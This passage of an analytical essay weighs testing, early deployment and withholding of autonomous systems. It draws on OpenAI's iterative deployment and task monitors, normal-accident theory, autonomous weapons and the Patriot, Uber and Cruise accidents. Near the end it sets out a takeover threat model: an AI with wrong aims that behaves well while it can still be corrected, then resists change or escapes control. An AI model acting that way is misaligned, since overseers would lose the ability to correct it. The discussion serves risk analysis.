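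OpenAI says the policy improves its understanding of safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and makes the benefits available to people. Its earlier statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, adds that people can contribute more usefully to the debate about AI once they have used it themselves. Kalra and Groves could compare the deaths that self-driving cars might cause with the deaths that human drivers cause every day. But OpenAI doesn't quantify any of its reasons or estimate what people lose when a model comes out six months late, so nobody can work out how much early harm the policy would justify.

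Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company was rewriting its own history. He argued that the document tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The text is more cautious than that. OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it allows that some future models may be too risky to release widely, in which case it might limit them to trusted users or release only tools the models had developed. But Brundage identifies a real danger. If use is the main source of evidence, a company that demands strong evidence before it holds a model back will tend to get that evidence too late. Lin and colleagues found the same circular problem with military robots.

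By July 2026 the emphasis had shifted from release to control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave its own staff limited access to a model that can work alone for long periods, and found unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can stop it. It restored limited access only after making these changes. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," so testing must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

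### What early errors have to be like

Both the RAND argument and iterative deployment work only if early errors are visible, correctable and small. Car errors are fairly visible, because a crash leaves a wreck, an injured person and usually a police report. But when an AI model writes a subtle security hole into a program, the error may go unnoticed for months. People may use the model a great deal in that time, which increases the fault's *exposure*, meaning the amount of use during which it could do harm. This is why monitoring is central to OpenAI's 2026 version of iterative deployment.

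An error is correctable if the maker can repair the fault and stop the harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can keep a copy. Even a quick withdrawal doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as publishing a secret.

OpenAI supports the assumption that errors are small with its belief that progress is gradual. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its worst mistake should be only slightly worse, and society will have had practice with the one before. But a small increase in capability can cause a large increase in harm. A model that narrowly fails to break out of a restricted computer does no damage, while a slightly better one that succeeds may do a lot. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier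 models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and in 2026 it added that the failures tests miss "may carry greater consequences" as models take on longer tasks. A typical early error in a car kills one person or a few, and the makers can learn from it before there are many more, but if a system's first serious error could kill thousands, its makers may have no chance to learn in time.

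## The case for limiting the system or not fielding it

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in 1984 that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them. He called these *normal accidents*, and he thought society should give up the technologies whose accidents could do the most harm. His theory appeals to people who want to limit or withhold autonomous systems, because it explains how several small faults, none of which would worry a tester, can combine into a disaster.

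### Complexity and tight coupling

The theory concerns systems with two properties. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see or understand at the time. In a system with *tight coupling*, one event leads straight to the next, with no slack for people to step in. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people who work on patient safety, explains that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain time. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over when a lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts are connected.

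The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had both properties when it partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Paul Scharre, then at the Washington think tank CNAS, retells the accident in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag for another system hid the indicator light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but the core still gave off heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam but stuck open, and its indicator light also failed.

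All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

Each of these faults would have been easy to repair on its own. Testing every part separately would not have prevented the accident, because it took several failures at once. In a plant with 1,000 parts that can fail, there are about 166 million combinations of three, and testing one a second would take more than five years. There are about eight trillion combinations of five, which would take some 260,000 years. Engineers can skip most combinations because most parts are unrelated, but a seal and a pair of pumps in different systems would have looked safe to skip. Tight coupling also leaves people too little time for the usual remedy, which is to notice something odd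 and work out the cause before it gets worse.

In *Normal Accidents*, published in The Montreal Review, Perrow calls an accident normal only if everyone was trying very hard to be safe, and he excludes both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Scharre counts Fukushima as a normal accident because an earthquake cut off the plant's grid power and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Perrow's reading is more convincing, since earthquakes at sea are known to cause tsunamis and higher walls would have kept this one out. The theory therefore explains fewer disasters than some of its followers think. But Perrow's advice doesn't depend on how many accidents are normal. He wanted existing nuclear plants abandoned because of their potential for catastrophe, which he would weigh against the cost of the alternatives.

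### How much damage before someone stops it

Scharre applies the theory to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. He measures the possible consequences of a failure by *damage potential*, the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on the task, the surroundings, the speed of attack, the ammunition, the range, and the time people need to notice the failure and stop it.

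He compares four weapons that home in on enemy radars. All four could use the same sensor and program, so a single fault could make any of them mistake a civilian object for an enemy radar.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | How long it can fly | What it can wrongly hit before someone steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, an existing missile | A person, before launch | About four and a half minutes | One target, near the intended one |
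| Harpy, an existing loitering weapon | The weapon, over a wide area | More than two and a half hours | One target for each Harpy already in the air |
| Drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | A person, each time | Hours | One target for each approval |
| Drone that doesn't ask (hypothetical) | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many targets as it has missiles |

The last drone is more dangerous than the others because nobody can correct it after the first mistake, although it is no more likely to misidentify a target.

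An autonomous system can fail less often than one under human control and still do far more harm, because identical copies share every fault. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way at once. Suppose a drone that needs human permission to fire hits a wrong target once in 1,000 missions, and its controllers stop it after that one strike. It would hit ten wrong targets in 10,000 missions. Over the same number of missions, the autonomous version meets the trigger for its fault on only one day, but 100 drones are in the air that day with four missiles each, so they could hit 400 wrong targets.

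The rate of such failures is also hard to determine. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, so the engineers were probably closer. A commander who hears that a weapon will hit friendly forces once in 10,000 encounters may think it safe, but a million encounters at that rate would produce 100 such attacks.

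Opponents are another source of failures, since they will look for behaviour they can predict and exploit, and their machines may react to yours in unexpected ways. In May 2010, trading programs helped to drive the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can impose such a halt on two armies at war.

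Scharre would have a person approve each attack wherever communications allow it, so that one wrong shot doesn't lead to the next. He accepts that a person may be too slow to approve every shot at incoming rockets and missiles. At least 30 countries have defences that can fire at these without approval, but people supervise the defences from the same base, ship or vehicle and can physically disable them. He thinks the military need would have to be very great to justify other uses of weapons that fire without approval, though he doesn't demand a ban.

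In 2014, the disarmament researcher John Borrie spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems at an event held by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) cites both him and Scharre but describes the human circuit breaker as less reliable. Operators tend to trust machines too much and may struggle to work out what a machine is doing in the few seconds available. A commander who wants to surprise the enemy may even cut the radio link through which an operator would watch the weapon. Adding a person or a backup device as a safeguard can also backfire, because every addition creates new interactions and may encourage people to take more risks.

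Machine learning makes supervision even harder. Engineers train a machine-learning program on examples instead of writing its rules, and UNIDIR noted in 2016 that they could not formally prove how such a program would behave. Its study warns that an operator who can't understand the machine may become a scapegoat for it.

Three Mile Island supports this objection, since the plant's trained operators still needed more than two hours to find the stuck valve. But Scharre claims only that a person can limit a failure, as American crews did after their Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. This works when the operator can recognise the failure, so it would work badly for a program that slowly misjudges which vehicles are military, because each wrong strike would look like a success on the operator's screen.

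UNIDIR's study discusses a ban on autonomous weapons, or a moratorium until states agree on how to prevent accidents and how to check that everyone complies. Anyone who wanted to introduce such a weapon would have to show that it was safe.

### Navies with few accidents

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with few accidents. Researchers call them *high-reliability organisations* and cite the crews of American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines as examples. These organisations train constantly, worry about failure even when all is going well, study near misses, and listen to experienced operators whatever their rank.

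Their success challenges a central part of Perrow's argument. He thought tight coupling called for central command, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity called for decisions by people on the spot, who understand the details. He believed no organisation could do both. Researchers on high reliability reply that good crews shift authority up or down as the situation demands. Some engineers also criticise *Normal accidents*. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), Nancy Leveson, an expert on system safety, studies the same features as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them.

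The best figures come from the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003, when an admiral reported the results to Congress, the navy had lost one more submarine, the USS Scorpion, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Submarines improved in other ways over those 88 years, so the programme can't account for all of the difference, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

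It is less clear that armies could copy the US Navy's submarine safety practices for autonomous weapons. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, so the danger depends on who runs the system as well as on the system itself. Autonomous weapons would spread to many countries and to units with far less training than submariners. A watchful crew also helps less when the machine acts out of its sight. The navy set up SUBSAFE in response to the loss of the Thresher, so its record shows how well an organisation can learn after a disaster that it survives.

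### Faults that begin with the contract

Both theories mostly concern what people do with a system once they have it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the important decisions about military software are made years earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90% of safety decisions to the stage when developers settle the concept.

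American contractors have usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which they settle the requirements, then design, build and test the software. Users try it out near the end, when large changes cost too much, so they may be left with confusing controls or known faults that nobody will pay to correct. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because its software became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on that long.

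Ding also has a different explanation for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner, which Arkin treats as a human failing and Hilliker as a failure of automation. In Ding's account, the crew misread the data, but the designers of the ship's Aegis system had made that mistake likely. The crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, though Aegis had correct data that it was climbing. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had pressed for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He was overruled, so operators had to work this out during combat by comparing altitude readings taken at different times.

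The navy followed the same pattern with the touch-screen steering on the USS John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. When the navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding proposes letting users try early versions and continuing to change the software in response. His example is a program the US Air Force used to plan flights out of Kabul in August 2021. When the number of flights overloaded it, the developers made several repairs within 12 hours with help from people at the operations centre.

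Ding makes a good case that many accidents that look inevitable result from bad purchasing. He has less evidence that his remedy would prevent them, because his one successful example is a planning tool that worked for 17 days, and he doesn't compare weapons developed with and without the remedy. He also accepts that users can't foresee every situation, so some of the accidents Perrow describes would remain. Because the remedy itself depends on learning from use, it suits software whose early failures people can tolerate. Ding himself doubts that it suits the control of nuclear weapons, where the argument for holding back is strongest.

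### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and it would restrict all others.

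Under the Red Cross's rule, not knowing what a weapon will do is reason enough to withhold it, so an army must produce its evidence before anyone gets hurt. This avoids the problem Lin and colleagues described, in which the most convincing proof of danger comes from a weapon's victims.

The rule concerns a weapon's effects, which makes it stricter than a test of whether the machine works as designed. A landmine does the same thing every time, but the soldier who lays it can't predict who will step on it. How much the rule forbids depends on the meaning of "sufficiently". A strict reading would forbid almost every first-generation weapon that relies on machine learning, while a loose one would allow any weapon that had passed the army's own tests.

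States came close to negotiating such a treaty in November 2026. They met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A group of government experts had drawn up "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with two other organisations, called for a one-year mandate to turn these into binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution to the same effect in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

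But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Russia dragged out the talks, which lasted through the night until 21 November. The United States also opposed binding rules. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

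The experts now have two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". As of the end of 2026, the general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them.

### First errors that leave no second generation

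RAND's argument for introducing self-driving cars early depends on the decades after the first errors being safer. If the first serious error kills the people who would have corrected it, there are no later gains to offset the loss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build AI far more capable than people. In their view, companies train AI systems without being able to tell what aims the training has produced. A system with the wrong aims would have a reason to stop people from changing them, and it would succeed if it were capable enough. Its makers can test it safely only while it is too weak to do this, so their method for making it safe must work the first time the system is strong enough to resist, in conditions they have never been able to try. Yudkowsky and Soares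 compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repair. They want governments to agree to halt the development of such systems.

In Scharre's terms, the time until a person can correct the failure is endless. The argument also fits the definition of a generation. An AI that has become able to escape control is in a new situation, even if its makers haven't changed its code, so its earlier good record is weak evidence of what it will do next. In a 2008 essay that UNIDIR quotes, Yudkowsky told a story, possibly untrue, about a program that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He wrote that such a program "will appear to work within a fixed context, then fail when the context changes".

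The usual reply is that AI becomes more capable in steps, so dangerous tendencies should first appear in systems too weak to do lasting damage, and makers can then correct them. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's iterative deployment. In 2026, OpenAI found and dealt with unwanted behaviour in a model while only its own staff could use it, which offers some support for this view.

Steady progress doesn't by itself answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because people may permanently lose the ability to correct a system even if its capability grows smoothly. OpenAI's side has to assume that the faults that matter will appear before that point, that people will recognise them, and that repairs will remove the faults and not just their visible symptoms. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to assume that at least one fatal fault stays hidden until the system passes that point, either because weaker systems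 never encounter the trigger or because a system with bad aims behaves well for as long as people can still change it.

The number of separate faults also matters. Suppose there are ten, any of which would be fatal. If each fault has a 90% chance of showing up in weaker systems, and makers then have a 90% chance of actually fixing it, they have an 81% chance of removing any given fault but only a 12% chance of removing all ten. If both figures are 99%, the chance of removing all ten is about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance that a fatal fault remains, which is a terrible risk when everyone may die. These figures assume that the faults are independent. One good method might remove all ten, which would make the odds much better, but makers might also miss all ten for the same reason. OpenAI's episode is evidence that warnings do occur and that a company can act on them, but it is little help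 in judging faults that would appear only in a system nobody could switch off.

Withholding a system also has drawbacks, which depend on the alternative. An army that gives up the fully autonomous radar-hunting drone can use the one that asks permission, though it is slower and needs a radio link. Giving up very capable AI might mean giving up cures for diseases, and there may be no safer version that could find them. Extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent, so even a small chance of it could justify a long delay. But the delay reduces the danger only if researchers use it to learn how to find or remove the faults, and only if nobody else builds the system in the meantime. States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years and have not yet agreed to negotiate a ban.

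## Why some errors appear only in use

Longer testing, early fielding and withholding a system are responses to errors that appear only in use. Which response makes sense depends partly on why testing missed the errors. More tests of the same kind would do little good if nobody could have imagined the errors, but if somebody already knew about them, the harm was avoidable without any new method. Investigators have examined four cases in enough detail to check the reason, two involving the American Patriot air-defence missile system and two involving self-driving cars.

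### The clock at Dhahran

The US Army designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. A battery would run in one place for only a few hours, then move so the enemy couldn't find it. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, batteries in the 1991 Gulf War instead stayed in fixed positions and faced Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about 3,750 miles an hour. On 25 February, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and nobody fired a Patriot at it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports.

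When Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud missile, the computer predicts the area where a Scud would be when the radar next looks. A device called the *range gate* then ignores everything outside that area. If the object appears inside it, the system accepts it as a Scud and can fire. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time that has passed, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

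The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But one-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals. It runs 0.000110011001100… for ever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it stored 0.00011001100110011001100 and dropped the rest. University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the loss at about 0.000000095 seconds for each tick of the clock. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so:

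ticks = 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000

clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The slow clock alone does not explain why the battery missed the Scud. To follow a missile, the software needs only the time between two radar pulses. If the times of both pulses are slow by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Over an interval of one second, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

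*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a short article by Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, supplied the missing step in the explanation. The original software was about 20 years old. When the army adapted it for use against fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a routine that converted the clock time more accurately, but they didn't insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted a slow time from an accurate one, and the whole error that had built up since the computer was last switched on stayed in the result.

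A Scud flying at 3,750 miles an hour covers about 575 metres in 0.34 seconds. GAO gives the distance as 687 metres, which implies about 2,000 metres a second, faster than the speed it states elsewhere. The gate was far from the missile on either figure, so the difference doesn't affect the outcome.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate, according to GAO (metres) |
|---|---|---|
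| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot system tracked a Scud by looking for it within a range gate, the area where it expected the missile to be. After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the gate had shifted by half its width, and the system could no longer track the Scud. At Dhahran, the gate had shifted five times that far.

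The error appeared only when the system ran for a long time without a restart. A thousand four-hour trials, each begun with a restart, would add up to 4,000 hours of testing without revealing it. The army did not run an endurance test until after the war.

Some people knew about the problem before the attack. Israeli crews recorded data from their Patriots, and on 11 February they told the American project office that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders also had portable recorders but didn't use them because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. In response to the Israeli warning, the project office wrote a correction, which it released on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how many hours that meant.

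GAO reports that the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. According to army documents cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), the tape carrying it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in the battery's computer until after the attack. The dates could both be right if the tape took two days to reach Dhahran. In the meantime, the crew could have solved the problem by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

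### Two friendly aircraft

In 2003 Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and fired at friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when the computer of an American battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification system, got no answer, and fired, killing both airmen on board.

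The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. One was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because the programmers had based it on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado coming down to land fitted it. The board thought the definition should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

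A working identification system would still have saved the aircraft. Coalition aircraft carried equipment that answers a radio query with a code, and a reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have stopped the computer from classifying the Tornado as a missile. Mode 4 had worked when ground staff checked it before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display, so the crew didn't know that their aircraft wasn't replying. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery didn't have the codes for it.

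The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could talk to headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them that the object was a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed.

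Each part of this arrangement had passed its own check. The transponder worked on the ground, the pilots followed the published route, and the board considered the Patriot crew fully trained. (The Register (2004) quoted a description of them as "inexperienced US troops", but the board objected that their training had covered generic threats rather than false alarms.) Nobody had tested the combination of a descending aircraft with a silent transponder and a battery that had no other way to identify it.

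*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that the failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement when they fired. The British board agreed on both points, but it counted the rules among the causes, and five of its eight factors concern Patriot and how the army used it. An air force that read only the American finding might repair its transponders without changing the missile batteries.

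Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, instantly killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The British board did not investigate his death, and its findings may not apply to the F/A-18. Still, the loss of a second friendly aircraft in less than two weeks makes it harder to believe that the main problem was a power supply in one Tornado.

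### The woman with the bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, as the table shows. The table uses data from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

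| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
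| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

This happened because the software predicted an object's path partly from how it classified the object, and because it assigned pedestrians no goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only by tracking their movement while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

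The other feature was that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. A single position gives no speed or direction. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and her earlier positions would have shown where she was going, but the software repeatedly reclassified her and stopped using them each time.

When Uber's self-driving car detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did nothing for a second. Uber had designed this pause, which it called "action suppression", to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and in such cases the design ruled out braking hard just to reduce the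 force of the impact. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

The lost positions did more harm than the car's deliberate pause before braking. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which was longer than it had left when it recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking without the pause would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 to about 35 miles an hour. Within the same limits, the car could have stopped from 44 miles an hour in a little over 40 metres. It had about 50 metres when it first classified the woman as a bicycle, but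 only about 22 when it recognised the emergency.

Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. In 18 months of testing at all its sites, the company had recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies that walked into the road, but its software had no category for people crossing outside crosswalks.

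The 50,000 trips must have included many pedestrians in the road, yet none of them had died. Some probably waited for the car. The software may have recognised others as pedestrians for long enough to predict their path, and in some cases an alert operator may have braked. By braking, the operator protects the pedestrian but also prevents the failure that would have exposed the fault, unless somebody later studies what the car would have done without her.

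After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions and allow for jaywalkers. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact. The Volvo had also left the factory with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off in autonomous mode because its radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and the car had no way to decide between conflicting commands to the brakes. When Volvo simulated 20 ways Herzberg might have walked, its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

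Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Volvo's result has some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British institute, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

### Twenty feet in San Francisco

The fourth case had no official investigation of the same kind. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, and its parent, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the lawyers' report with a California regulator. The safety of Cruise's engineering practices was outside the scope of both reports. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), who works on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon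 University, combined the two reports' timelines and drew his own engineering lessons.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car set off from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was entering the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal, and she walked through the Cruise car's lane first. As she did, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane when it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a person in a crosswalk.

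Then oncoming traffic blocked the pedestrian's way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software was tracking both, and the paths it predicted for them crossed, but it didn't account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 miles an hour. About a second later the software lost track of her as a pedestrian, and then recognised her only intermittently.

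The pedestrian came off the Nissan into the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked at that moment. The car sent the command to brake about half a second later, when it detected something in the road, and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove off at up to 7.7 miles an hour with the woman beneath it. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to such impacts by pulling over to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the engineering term for a stable stop out of danger. The woman's body held back one of the front wheels until the wheel spun. The software classified this as a problem with the car's grip and stopped the car after 20 feet. She survived,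 but the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if the software had not stopped it then.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent blamed the second movement on software errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over.

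Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman classifies the cause as a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the parts worked as designed but the design was inadequate. Testing the car against its specification would not have revealed the fault, because the fault was in the specification itself.

The public learned late about the car's second movement, in which it dragged the woman. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but staff who briefed regulators played a video without mentioning it. In three of those meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The press saw a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

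### What the tests had left out

Only some of the four cases involved conditions too rare for any test to include. A Cruise car could drive for years without another driver throwing a person into its path. But a 100-hour run was normal for a battery in a fixed position, and the army could have arranged one at any time by leaving a computer switched on. More testing eventually reveals rare triggers, but not those that the test method excludes.

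In the two car accidents, the design also lacked a category for what happened. Uber's software had no category for jaywalkers, and Cruise's had none for collisions between other road users. Testing often misses such gaps because the engineers who design the tests usually think of the same categories as the engineers who wrote the software. Cruise's staff called the San Francisco case an "insane hypothetical" when investigators asked about it. A category can also do harm by being too wide. Patriot's programmers tried to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world, and the resulting definition included a friendly Tornado aircraft coming in to land.

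With machine learning, the gap may be in the training examples rather than in a list that somebody wrote. Arthur Holland Michel examined this problem in *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 study for UNIDIR. A system that performs well on data like its training data can fail when the data in the field are different, incomplete or false. All of these are likely in war, because conditions change quickly and enemies try to deceive. Commanders can be sure that such failures will occur, but they cannot predict when or in what form. A gap in the training examples might explain part of the San Francisco case, because Cruise used machine learning to predict that the woman would clear the lane, and fewer people get stuck in the middle of a crossing than reach the other side. It does not explain the failure at Dhahran, where better data would not have changed the arithmetic.

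Several of the faults caused harm only in combination with another part of the system. The error in Patriot's clock cancelled out as long as the whole program used the same conversion, but not once parts of the program used a more accurate routine. Uber's engineers and Volvo's had each built a braking system, yet the car had less protection in autonomous mode than when it left the factory. In the Tornado's case, the parts that interacted belonged to two countries' forces and included people. Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict this pattern, but engineers could have found these interactions by looking for them, since each involved only a few parts that they already knew were connected.

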